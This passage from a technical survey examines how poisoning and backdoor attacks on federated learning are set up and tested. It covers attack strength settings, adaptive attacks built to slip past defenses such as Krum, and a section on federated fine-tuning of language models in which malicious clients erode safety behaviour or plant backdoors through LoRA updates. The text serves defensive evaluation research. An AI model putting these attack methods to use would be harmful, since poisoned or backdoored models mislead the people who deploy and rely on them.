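The training algorithm made a big difference on MNIST, as the table shows. All three runs used the Fang attack. The first row gives the original FedRecover study's results as quoted by Khan and colleagues, who ran the other two themselves.

| Training on MNIST | Rounds | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD, original FedRecover study | 2,000 | 96% | 81% |
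| FedSGD, rerun | 2,000 | 92% | 80% |
| FedAvg, tuned | 50 | 98% | 96% |

They attribute the difference to FedAvg's speed, which leaves the attacker fewer rounds. With 20 malicious clients in every round, the attacker sends 40,000 updates in 2,000 rounds but only 1,000 in 50.

Counting updates is misleading because a FedAvg update contains many training steps. This makes honest updates larger, so a malicious update can be larger too without standing out. A better measure is how much damage the attacker does relative to the progress honest clients make in the same round.

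Taking more local steps should weaken the Fang attack. Each step includes random error from the small batch of examples it uses. Over E steps, progress grows roughly in proportion to E, but the random error grows only in proportion to √E because errors in different directions partly cancel. After 16 steps, the random spread between honest clients is therefore about a quarter as large, relative to progress, as after one step. The Fang attack keeps its malicious updates near the edge of the honest range, so a narrower range limits how far they can deviate. Lasting differences between clients' data don't cancel, so the benefit should be smaller when the data is very uneven.

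Another reason training time may matter less than it seems is that the lower limit on the error from the previous section depends on the malicious share and on how uneven the data is, but not on the number of rounds. Stopping after 50 rounds also ends the attack, but a company that needs to keep training its model on new data can't do that. Attacking the FedAvg model for 2,000 rounds would show whether fast training prevents the damage or only delays it.

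Tuning probably also explains part of the gap. Khan and colleagues chose the FedAvg settings for high accuracy but copied the FedSGD settings from earlier papers. Without an attack, their FedSGD model reached 92% on MNIST, about what a simple linear classifier achieves. On FashionMNIST, FedSGD reached 75% and FedAvg 87%. The FedSGD models were probably undertrained, and an undertrained model's correct predictions have smaller margins, so an attack can overturn them more easily. The experiment changed the algorithm, the number of rounds and the quality of tuning together, so it can't separate their effects. It does show that a poorly trained baseline can make an attack look much stronger than it would against a well-trained model.

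Fast training doesn't help every defense. Khan and colleagues attacked FLDetector on FashionMNIST, with 20% of clients malicious and sending updates built to match its predictions. With FedSGD, FLDetector missed 30% of the malicious clients and wrongly removed 62% of the honest ones. With FedAvg, it missed all of the malicious clients and wrongly removed 6% of the honest ones. A plausible reason is that a client's update is harder to predict after FedAvg's many local steps, and this attack scales its deviation to the usual prediction error.

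### FedRecover and the case for starting over

When FedRecover repairs a poisoned model, it estimates most of the honest clients' updates with the formula

estimated update = old update + H · (recovered model − old model)

where H describes how the client's gradient changes as the model changes. The server works out an approximation of H from its records. The estimate is good while the recovered model stays close to the old one and gets worse as they drift apart. To limit the error, the server asks for real updates in the first T_w rounds, in every T_c-th round after that, in the last T_f rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Out of T rounds, the number with real updates is therefore at least

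T_w + (T − T_w − T_f)/T_c + T_f

The table applies this formula to Khan and colleagues' settings, leaving out the final T_f rounds.

| Dataset | Training | Without attack | After attack | After FedRecover | Rounds with real updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FedSGD, 2,000 rounds | 92% | 80% | 91% | 218 (11%) |
| FashionMNIST | FedSGD, 2,000 rounds | 75.2% | 64% | 72.7% | 218 (11%) |
| FEMNIST | FedAvg, 200 rounds | 82% | 66% | 74% | 29 (15%) |

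FEMNIST ended 8 points short in these figures, though Khan and colleagues put the gap at 11 points elsewhere. CIFAR-10 ended 19 points short, even though the server got real updates in at least 28 of its 100 rounds, a larger share than for any dataset in the table. The training algorithm doesn't explain this, because MNIST and FashionMNIST recovered completely with the same algorithm, FedAvg. The harder datasets seem to produce worse estimates.

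However, FedRecover's success on MNIST depends on the slow FedSGD baseline. It restored the FedSGD model to 91% accuracy, but the tuned FedAvg model still had 96% under attack, without any repair. With FedAvg on MNIST and FashionMNIST, retraining from scratch with only the honest clients matched FedRecover when both used the same number of real updates. It did better than FedRecover in the 40-round comparison described earlier.

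Both methods require knowing who the attackers were. Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover on FEMNIST with 30% of malicious clients left in and 30% of honest clients removed by mistake. Its accuracy was 67%, compared with 66% for the poisoned model. Doubling the number of initial rounds with real updates raised this to 70%. Retraining with the same faulty list would also let malicious clients back in, so FedRecover isn't necessarily worse than retraining in this case.

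### Starting from a trained model

A simulation can begin with a random model or with one that honest clients have already trained. Dao and colleagues began with a ResNet-18 that honest clients had trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 rounds, to 74% accuracy. They then ran each defense for 300 rounds without attackers, so that the model could adjust to it, and attacked for the next 300 rounds.

Starting from an already trained model matches the situation of an app that has been in use for a while, but it can hide how much accuracy a defense prevents the model from gaining during training. One study therefore also trained FEMNIST models from scratch with each defense and no attackers. Plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy and norm clipping 73.3%, but the median reached only 54.1%, robust learning rate 27.9% and FoolsGold 10.2%. Robust learning rate had been very effective in the attack tests on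 FEMNIST, where it held the fixed-trigger backdoor to 0.2%, but using it from the start of training would have produced a model that was wrong most of the time.

A trained model also lets the attacker look for triggers that already fool it. In IBA, an attack that trains a small network to generate its trigger, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was up to 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything. Papers that start from a trained model should therefore report the success rate just before poisoning begins, because the server can't reduce that initial rate by filtering out poisoned updates.

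Dao and colleagues didn't run the same attacks on untrained models, so their results can't show how much the starting point matters. In theory it could matter a lot for untargeted attacks. Early in training, honest clients send large updates that mostly point in the same direction. Near the end, their updates are small and mostly noise, and the proof for Krum doesn't cover that case.

### Larger models

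Model size affects defenses that compare whole updates, such as Krum. If each parameter varies between honest clients with a standard deviation of σ, two honest updates to a model with d parameters are about √(2d) · σ apart. If a malicious client sends a normal-looking update but moves one parameter by 1,000σ, its distance from an honest update is about √(2d + 1,000²) · σ, which is nearly the same when d is much larger than a million.

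Suppose a malicious client alters one parameter. In a model with 20,000 parameters, honest updates are 200σ apart and the malicious update is 1,020σ from them, so it stands out. In a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, the distances are about 4,690σ and 4,796σ, and this 2% difference is easily lost in the ordinary variation between clients. The coordinate-wise median would still ignore the altered value, because it is computed separately for each parameter.

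Neither the calculation nor the experiments here settle whether large models are always harder to defend. The AlexNet and ResNet-20 runs differ in more than the model, as do the ResNet-18 and LeNet runs. Testing the effect of size would require training several widths of one network with the same clients, attack and amount of tuning.

### Text, tables and engine sensors

Dao and colleagues planted backdoors in two text models, one that judges the sentiment of tweets and one that predicts the next word in Reddit comments. Malicious clients, 10% of the total, poisoned all their examples and enlarged their updates for 200 rounds. The backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, even 200 rounds after the attack ended. Dao and colleagues report no results for defenses on these tasks. Norm clipping would be the obvious one to try, because it completely stopped a single round of enlarged updates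 on CIFAR-10.

For tabular data, Chen and colleagues' tests, described earlier, used no defense, so they can't show which aggregation rule works best.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) compares aggregation rules for models that predict engine wear from sensor readings. With six clients, two of them malicious and working together, the prediction error was 84.0 with the trimmed mean, 37.3 with the median and 20.8 with Krum set to f = 2. The trimmed mean did no better than plain averaging.

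This probably has more to do with the number of clients than with engines. With six clients, if both attackers send values that are too high and the trimmed mean cuts one value from each end, one malicious value stays in the average. The median is the average of the third and fourth values, which are both honest. With four clients, cutting one value from each end leaves the two middle values, so the trimmed mean is the same as the median, and their results in the paper's four-client tests are identical. Krum's proof doesn't guarantee its good result, because it requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of clients, and here both 2f + 2 and n are 6.

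### Language models

Companies and hospitals might use federated learning to fine-tune an existing language model on their own examples of instructions and answers. Clients usually do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and, for each large weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. With a rank of 4, each client sends 32,768 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of nearly 17 million.

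In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. This lowered the model's safety rate by up to 70%, and six existing defenses recovered at most 4 percentage points. The paper argues that honest and malicious clients are hard to tell apart because both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, though honest clients do so with harmless questions. The paper's proposed defense leaves the clients' updates unchanged. The server instead fine-tunes the combined model on safe examples, which recovered up to 69 points.

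*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B. The honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat conversations. The table gives two safety scores out of 100, one from matching patterns in the answers and one from a language model acting as judge.

| Aggregation | Malicious clients | Pattern score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | None | 90.8 | 75.8 |
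| Plain averaging | 30% | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 30% | 51.5 | 11.4 |
| FLAME | 30% | 52.5 | 18.5 |
| FoolsGold | 30% | 53.3 | 18.1 |
| DnC | 30% | 60.0 | 16.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 30% | 60.2 | 20.6 |
| Safe-FedLLM, best version | 30% | 91.9 | 77.1 |

Multi-Krum was the best of the older rules here, but when the honest clients used the WildChat dataset instead, its pattern score was 46.0, below plain averaging's 49.4. The choice of dataset therefore still matters for language models. The model's general usefulness, scored from 1 to 10, was 2.7 without attackers and 3.2 with them, so measuring usefulness alone would not have revealed the attack.

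Safe-FedLLM trains a simple classifier to recognize malicious LoRA updates. Its results can be compatible with Ye and colleagues' claim that the updates are indistinguishable, because a small, consistent difference in one direction hardly affects the total distance that Krum measures, but a classifier can learn to detect it from examples. Unlike the older rules, Safe-FedLLM needs labeled examples of malicious updates before training begins. Its near-perfect score was also reported by the group that designed it, and an attacker who knows about the classifier could try to avoid the pattern it detects.

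Krum did better against backdoors in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), which fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with ten clients and evenly spread data. All the clients were honest, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples from public sources. Krum and FreqFed, a defense that analyzes the frequency components of updates, kept the backdoor's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, although the paper's abstract calls existing defenses "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat.

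The undefended runs help show how much of that success is due to the defenses. When one client in ten was affected, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time under plain averaging, so Krum had almost nothing to stop. When four in ten were affected, it worked more than 60% of the time without a defense, and Krum made a substantial difference. When more than half were affected, both defenses failed, as expected, because they rely on an honest majority. An attacker can reach that limit more easily here than by attacking devices, because many clients may download the same popular dataset.

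These studies confirm on language models that ordinary performance can hide targeted damage and that Krum depends on a clean majority. They leave open whether fast training protects language models, and whether an untargeted attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean would work as well on them as it did on CIFAR-10. In the comparisons above, attackers only poison the training data and never alter an update directly.

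LoRA also gives attackers an opening that they don't have with image models. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that clients send the matrices A and B separately and the server never checks their product, which is what changes the model. Suppose, for simplicity, that A and B are single numbers and honest clients send either 1 and 1 or −1 and −1, so the product is always 1. A malicious client that sends 1 and −1 uses only values that honest clients also send, but its product is −1. A defense that inspects A and B separately would find nothing unusual.

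## Which attacks should a defense face, and how strong should they be?

A defense can pass a test because the test used a kind of attack it stops, or because the test set the attack's strength badly. Blanchard and colleagues (2017) tested Krum against an attacker who reversed the honest update and greatly enlarged it, and Krum easily discarded the altered update. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) sent the reversed update at its normal size or smaller, and Krum failed.

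### The standard attacks

The table lists attacks that recur in benchmarks. The formulas follow Zhang and colleagues, with signs changed to fit updates that point toward improvement. Δ̄ is the mean of the honest updates, σ is their standard deviation for each parameter, w is the shared model and X is the model the attacker wants.

| Attack | What a malicious client sends | What the attacker needs |
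|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Random numbers with a chosen variance | Nothing |
| Sign flipping | −λ times its own honest update | Its own data |
| Label flipping | An update trained on wrong labels | Its own data |
| A Little Is Enough (ALIE) | Δ̄ − zσ | The mean and spread of honest updates, or an estimate |
| Inner product manipulation | −ε · Δ̄ | The mean of honest updates |
| Mimic | A copy of one honest update | That update |
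| Fang attack (Krum version) | A step of size λ against the honest direction in every parameter | Other attackers' updates, and the aggregation rule or a guess at it |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | Δ̄ + γp, where p is a harmful direction | The honest updates |
| BadNets | An update trained partly on images with a trigger | Its own data |
| Distributed backdoor | The same, with only a piece of the trigger | Coordination among attackers |
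| Model replacement | (n/η) · (X − w) | n and η, or an estimate |
| Edge cases | An update trained on rare inputs with wrong labels | A supply of rare inputs |
| Neurotoxin | A backdoored update limited to parameters that honest clients rarely change | The recent changes to the shared model |

Noise, sign flipping and label flipping test whether a defense can remove updates that are plainly wrong. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) uses noise with a mean and variance of 0.1. For a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, that noise has a length of about 1,100. This is probably far longer than an honest update, so any limit on length would defeat it. Label flipping is subtler because the malicious client still trains. The usual version changes label l to L − 1 − l, where L is the number of classes. *FedGraM* (2025) describes a harsher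 version, in which the malicious clients train their own model and give each example the label that this model rates least likely.

ALIE and inner product manipulation test aggregation rules that rely on distance or on the order of values. The proofs for Krum and the median show that the server's result stays within a certain distance of the honest mean. Xie and colleagues point out that training also needs the result to point in roughly the right direction. Near the end of training the honest mean is close to zero, so a result can be within that distance and still point in the opposite direction. In their example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1.

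The median had earlier succeeded against label flipping in tests by Yin and colleagues. Xie and colleagues think this was because flipped labels probably produced malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, where they partly cancel. An effective attack on the median puts all the malicious values on one side.

The Fang attack, Min-Max and Min-Sum search for the largest deviation that meets a condition. In the Krum version of the Fang attack, the condition is that Krum selects the malicious update. In Min-Max, the malicious update can't be further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In Min-Sum, the sum of the malicious update's squared distances to the honest updates can't exceed the largest such sum for an honest update. These limits make Min-Max and Min-Sum suitable for testing defenses that filter by distance, and neither attack requires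 knowing which defense the server uses.

Backdoors test whether a defense can detect an update that doesn't change ordinary accuracy. A test should include several kinds, because a defense that stops one may fail against another. When Dao and colleagues repeatedly attacked the Krum defense on FEMNIST, a backdoor with a fixed trigger succeeded 0.2% of the time and an edge-case backdoor succeeded 96.5% of the time. Edge-case backdoors mislabel inputs that honest clients seldom have, such as digits from historical Swedish documents added to MNIST, so honest training does little to correct the wrong labels.

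### How large a deviation ALIE should use

The formula for z given earlier is meant to make the malicious value the median. With 50 clients, 12 of them malicious, the attacker needs 26 for a majority, so 14 of the 38 honest clients must have values further out than the malicious one. The other 24 are on the near side of it, so Φ(z) must be below 24/38 ≈ 0.63, and z is about 0.34.

*A Little Is Enough*, the 2019 preprint by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg that introduced the attack, divides by all 50 clients instead, which gives (50 − 14)/50 = 0.72 and a z of 0.58. Dividing by 38, as Zhang and colleagues do, makes more sense because only the honest clients' values are spread out around the mean. But two groups, each following one version of the formula, could differ by 70% in the strength of their attack.

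In their main experiments, Baruch and colleagues used larger values of z than their own formula gives. On MNIST, with 12 malicious clients among 51, the formula in the preprint gives 0.60, and they set z to 1.5. They explain this as leaving some room below 1.75, but 1.75 is their result for 24 malicious clients among 50. On CIFAR-10, they set z to 1 with 20% malicious clients. The damage ALIE is known for therefore came from deviations about two to two and a half times as large as the formula allows.

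This helps to explain why ALIE had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which used the formula to set z. Baruch and colleagues measured each model's sensitivity by shifting every client's parameters by z standard deviations, with no defense.

| z | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

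CIFAR-10 was much the more fragile dataset here but looked almost immune in Zhang and colleagues' results, which suggests that the formula's z was too small there. The networks also differed, though, and the same z can correspond to different distances because σ varies. If honest clients compute their gradients on four times as many examples, σ halves, and the attacker has to double z to push the model equally far.

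Other researchers set z in various ways. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses 1, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses 1.5. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) computes z from the formula with 11 of 25 workers malicious, which gives 1.07 or 1.41, depending on the denominator. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the computed value was ineffective in a cross-silo setting and uses slightly more than 1 instead. Readers therefore learn little from a result labeled "ALIE" unless they know z.

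### Why a larger deviation can do less damage

A bigger deviation pushes the model further if the server accepts it, but it is easier to detect. Another example from Xie and colleagues shows both effects. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 (mean 0.22), and three malicious clients all send the same negative value. Xie and colleagues worked out Krum's result when that value is −0.1. The other results in the table follow from the definitions of the rules, with clipping at 0.5.

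| Malicious value | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.52 |
| Norm clipping | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Krum | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Krum selects the malicious value as long as it is close to the honest ones, because the three malicious updates are identical and count as one another's close neighbors. Beyond about −0.22, the distance to the nearest honest updates becomes too large, and Krum returns an honest 0.14. As the malicious value becomes more negative, the damage to plain averaging keeps growing, while clipping stops the damage from growing past the threshold. The median stays the same because the malicious values are already the lowest. A test at −0.1 would therefore rank Krum last and plain averaging joint first, while a test at −2 would reverse that order.

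Xie and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and evenly spread data. With 11 malicious workers, Krum failed when ε was 0.1, 0.5 or 1 but succeeded when it was 10. With 12 malicious workers, the median failed whenever ε was positive, and it stopped making progress at ε = 0, when the malicious workers sent only zeros.

Papers scale this attack differently, so anyone copying a value of ε has to check what it multiplies. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* writes the malicious update as (1 − ζ) times the mean and sets ζ to 1.1, which is equivalent to ε = 0.1. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) uses the same form, so a factor of 2 in that paper is plain sign flipping. Zhang and colleagues' formula multiplies ε by the sum of the honest updates, whereas Xie and colleagues use the mean. With 38 honest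 clients and ε = 0.1, the sum version would send −3.8 times the mean instead of −0.1 times, a much stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a mean in their text, however, so the formula may just be misprinted.

### Attacks that choose their own strength

Min-Max and Min-Sum recalculate γ in each round, but this may not avoid the problem, because their limits depend on how much honest updates differ. When honest clients agree, the limits leave the attack very little room.

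For Min-Sum, the malicious update works out to be exactly as far from the honest mean as the most distant honest update. With the earlier honest updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, the attacker sends 0.9, and plain averaging gives 1.02 instead of 1.05. With the uneven updates of −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 2.4, the attacker sends −0.6, and the average falls from 1.05 to 0.72.

*FedReview* (2024) found both attacks ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server had no defense. After many local steps, the honest mean is long compared with the differences between clients. If the mean has length 10 and the limit allows a γ of 4, the malicious client sends an update of length 6 that still points in the honest direction. This slows training a little without reversing it. *FedReview* therefore relies mainly on a simple scaled attack with a suitable factor.

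Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Averaged over their defenses and both data splits, Min-Max lowered accuracy by about 10 points with FedSGD and by less than 1 point with FedOpt, which has more local training. But on unevenly split MNIST with FedOpt, it cut accuracy from 91.4% to 35.2%. These attacks are weak in some settings, so researchers have to check whether their own setting is one of them.

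Published descriptions of Min-Sum also differ. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) gives the limit used here. *FedGraM* requires the sum of the malicious update's distances to all honest updates to be no larger than the distance between two honest updates, which an attacker facing dozens of honest clients could hardly ever satisfy. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the limit is the sum of the distances between all pairs of honest updates, which would permit a far larger deviation. The code may well be correct in both cases, but anyone who implemented the two printed formulas would run very different attacks.

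### Strength settings in backdoor tests

Backdoor attacks have more settings than untargeted ones, and several of them can decide the verdict.

The share of poisoned examples controls how quickly a malicious client learns the backdoor and how unusual its update looks. Zhang and colleagues poison 20 of every 64 training examples on a malicious client, the same share as Dao and colleagues. If one client in ten is malicious, about 3% of the examples used in a round carry the trigger. According to Dao and colleagues, the low share of poisoned examples helped repeated attacks get past the median and the trimmed mean, so raising it may help the defense.

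A larger trigger is easier for the model to learn but also easier for a person to see. Dao and colleagues use squares of 4 by 4 pixels on FEMNIST, 5 by 5 on CIFAR-10 and 10 by 10 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images. Each square covers 2.0% to 2.4% of the image, so the triggers are about equally conspicuous.

The natural scaling factor for a malicious update is n/η, where n is the number of clients per round and η is the server's learning rate. If the honest updates nearly cancel out, a single client that multiplies its update by this factor replaces the shared model with its own. With ten clients per round, the factor is 10 when η is 1 and 100 when η is 0.1. Clients usually know neither n nor η and have to estimate the factor by trial. Scaling makes the update very long, so this attack mainly tests whether the server limits update length.

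However, enlarged updates don't always help the defense. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a fixed trigger got past Krum 5.1% of the time when attackers sent normal-sized updates over many rounds, and 75.8% of the time after a single round of enlarged ones. The trimmed mean showed the opposite pattern, as described earlier. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, which misled Krum. This explanation can't be complete, because Krum held the same single-round attack to 0.6% on the handwritten characters.

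Some attacks also have a setting that trades effect against stealth. In model replacement, the malicious client minimizes

α · (error on its training data, including triggers) + (1 − α) · (how unusual its model looks)

and a higher α gives a stronger and more visible backdoor. Baruch and colleagues used a similar α in a backdoor version of ALIE, with 24% of the workers malicious. When they set z and α to 0.2 on MNIST, the trigger worked 36.9% of the time with plain averaging and at least 99.9% of the time with the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, a rule that uses Krum to pick a set of updates and then averages the values near their median. A reader might conclude that plain averaging is the safest choice. But when they raised z to 1 and α to 0.5, the trigger worked 100% of the time with plain averaging too, and the model still classified 95.6% of ordinary inputs correctly.

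The length of the attack matters because the model needs time to learn a backdoor, and a window of 20 rounds would make a slow, quiet attack look harmless. Dao and colleagues attack for 300 rounds, during which the server receives about 300 malicious updates. They then train for another 300 rounds without attackers and count the rounds in which the trigger still works more than half the time.

That count is hard to interpret at both ends of its range. The IBA attack scored 299 rounds on CIFAR-10 with nearly every defense, which is presumably the most that a 300-round follow-up can record, so the backdoor may have lasted much longer. A score of 0 can mean that a backdoor faded at once, but it can also mean that the backdoor was always too weak. The distributed trigger scored 0 with plain averaging because it never worked more than 46.1% of the time and so never reached the threshold from which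 the count starts.

### How to run a strength sweep

A strength sweep repeats an experiment at several attack strengths. The range should extend far enough in both directions to show where the damage peaks. If accuracy is still falling at the highest setting, the researcher hasn't found the worst case. Xie and colleagues' values for Krum, from 0.1 to 10, are a good model because the range is wide and includes the point where Krum starts to succeed. For ALIE, a reasonable set would be 0, the formula's value, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, with more values near the peak.

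Every defense needs its own sweep, since the table above shows that the worst strength for Krum is nearly harmless to the median. The researcher also has to repeat the sweep for each dataset, training algorithm and degree of unevenness, because these change σ and the distance between honest updates. *FedSECA* instead chose its z by the damage it did to an undefended server. That guarantees that the attack harms plain averaging, but it may favor robust rules. Plain averaging dilutes the malicious updates, so hurting it takes a large deviation, which a filter detects most easily.

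An attack's strength can change during training. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* lets the attack factor for ALIE and inner product manipulation vary from one iteration to the next. This makes sense because honest updates shrink and spread out as training continues, so a factor that the server fails to detect in round 10 may stand out in round 500.

Reporting the lowest accuracy from many runs biases the result, because accuracy varies with the random seed and the lowest of 30 results will be low partly by chance. The researcher can avoid this by using one set of seeds to find the attack strength that lowers accuracy most, then reporting accuracy at that strength with new seeds. Running time can also be a problem. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues measured the Fang attack's running time at 97 times that of training without an attack, mostly because of its search, whereas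 ALIE and inner product manipulation need only simple calculations.

### Runs without an attack or without a defense

Attacking an undefended server shows whether the attack works at all, but plain averaging isn't always the weakest rule. Baruch and colleagues found that under the ALIE attack on CIFAR-10, the model lost 28% of its accuracy with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These must be relative losses, since the model's accuracy was only 59.6% to begin with. On MNIST, 24% of workers shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations, which moved the average by only 0.36 standard deviations.

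To claim success against ALIE, a defense has to be compared with plain averaging as well as with other robust rules. The comparison with plain averaging is unfair to the defense in one respect, because a single client could ruin plain averaging by sending a huge update. Baruch and colleagues suggest combining the two attacks, with one malicious worker sending a huge update and the others using ALIE. A server facing this combination can't protect itself by switching to plain averaging.

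Running the defense without an attack shows how much it harms normal training. It also exposes defenses that catch attackers by flagging nearly everyone. BackdoorIndicator, which plants a test task in the shared model and checks how clients' updates affect it, caught every malicious update in Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with distributed triggers, but only 13.7% of the updates it flagged were malicious. With 10 attackers among 100 clients and 10 clients per round, about 15% of updates are malicious in rounds that contain any, so flagging every client would have done about as well. In their FEMNIST results, BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1% of updates in rounds without attackers, and accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

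Training on only the honest clients, with no defense or attacker, gives the accuracy that a perfect defense could reach. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* compares robust rules facing 14 honest and 11 malicious workers with plain averaging over 14 honest workers. Averaging over 25 honest workers would set the target too high, because no defense can recover the data that 11 more honest workers would have contributed.

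For backdoors, the equivalent baseline is the trigger's success rate before any poisoning, which for IBA on CIFAR-10 was already up to 60%. Against the robust learning rate defense, IBA's trigger worked 60.8% of the time at the end of the attack. Since the rate may have been almost that high before poisoning, the defense may have blocked much of the poisoning's effect. It didn't block all of it, because the success rate reached 100% in at least one round.

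## What does a test against an adaptive attacker require?

A strength sweep finds the most damaging setting of an existing attack. An adaptive attack, as the term is used here, is a new attack designed to get past a particular defense by someone who knows how that defense works. The defense's true accuracy under attack is the lowest accuracy that malicious clients could cause with anything they might send during training. A benchmark with a fixed list of 15 attacks finds only the lowest accuracy over those 15, which is an upper bound on the true figure. A good adaptive attack brings this bound closer to the true figure, but it is still an upper bound because a better attack may exist.

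A fixed list of attacks can also mislead someone improving a defense. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) points out that the Fang attack can weaken when the server adds another check, such as clustering, to the rule the attack was designed for. A designer who adds clustering and reruns the same attack will see accuracy rise, even if an attack designed for both the rule and the clustering would do as much damage as before. In the paper's own attack, a coordinator runs a copy of the server's defense on each candidate update before choosing what to send.

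Some papers use "adaptive" in a different sense. In *A3FL*, the attacker adapts to how the shared model changes during training, not to a particular defense. Running A3FL against a defense is therefore not an adaptive test in the sense used here.

### Lessons from adversarial examples

Researchers first met this problem with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a trained model gets them wrong. In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advised anyone proposing a defense to attack it with knowledge of how it works (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defenses whose designers had tried to test them adaptively. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defense.

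An adversarial example targets a fixed model, but a poisoning attack in federated learning changes the model, so the attacker has to recompute the attack in every round. Small deviations that the server accepts can also add up across rounds.

Malicious clients can also work together to change what looks normal. The Multi-Metrics defense scores each client's model by its distances to all the others and keeps the 30% with the lowest scores. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked it with malicious clients that lowered their own scores while raising those of honest clients.

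Finally, the attacker may not see what the honest clients send, and then has to guess which updates the server will accept.

### Stating what the attacker knows

Papers mean different things by "the attacker knows the defense." Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, tested nine defenses and proposed a tenth, MESAS. Their attacker knows the server's code but learns what honest models look like by training some on its own data.

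| Source | Knowledge of the defense | Honest updates |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The aggregation rule | Visible, unless stated otherwise |
| Krauß and Dmitrienko | The server's code, including the defense | Estimated from the attacker's own data |
| Fenaux and colleagues | The aggregation rule and its settings | Visible before the attacker sends its own |

The table omits a fourth item, the private data that some servers hold, such as the small clean dataset in FLTrust. The MASA defense also relies on such a dataset, and Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the attacker use its own clean data as a substitute.

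### Turning the defense into a constraint

An adaptive attack maximizes harm, subject to the server accepting the update. The constraint depends on the defense, and norm clipping has the simplest one. The server shrinks updates longer than τ, so the attacker sends an update of exactly that length:

Δ′ = τ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Krum has no such formula, but an attacker who can simulate it can search. Fenaux and colleagues take a point between the harmful update and the honest mean:

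Δ′ = α · Δ_mal + (1 − α) · Δ̄

where Δ_mal is the update the attacker would like to send. They look for the largest α at which Krum still selects Δ′, by halving the interval up to ten times.

In the earlier example with honest updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, the malicious fifth client wants to send −10, but Krum rejects that update. The search ends at α = 13/1024, where the client sends 0.91 and Krum selects its update. The shift from the honest mean of 1.05 is small, but a real model has millions of parameters, and the attacker can shift all of them toward a backdoor.

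A large model lets the attacker add a larger harmful push than this example suggests. Suppose the data is evenly distributed across clients and each honest update differs from the mean by random noise with squared length s. In squared distance, two honest updates are then about 2s apart, but each is only about s from the honest mean. A malicious update equal to that mean plus a harmful push of length r is at a squared distance of about s + r² from every honest update. Krum therefore ranks it above the honest updates as long as r² is below about s, so the push can be about as long as the typical honest deviation.

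That room depends on the attacker seeing the honest updates. A lone client that can't see them starts from its own honest update, which is already 2s from the others, so it has no room to push. Four malicious clients that average their own honest updates get to within about 1.25s and regain most of the room. They gain more by sending identical updates, because the distances between them are then zero, which lowers their Krum scores. Whether Krum passes an adaptive test can therefore depend on whether the test assumes the attacker sees the honest updates.

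### Several checks at once

If a defense uses a smooth score, such as the angle between updates, the attacker can include the score in training. The usual method, from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, is the weighted sum given earlier for model replacement. A fixed α balances the error on the attacker's task against how suspicious the update looks. If α is poorly chosen, the attack fails, and the designer may wrongly credit the defense. The method also works poorly when a defense uses several checks. Krauß and Dmitrienko consider a main error of 10 and two suspicion terms of 1 and 0.0001. Training barely reduces the last term because it is already close to zero, even if that value is highly suspicious by the defense's standard. Krauß and Dmitrienko therefore scale every term up to the size of the largest, here by multiplying the suspicion terms by 10 and 100,000.

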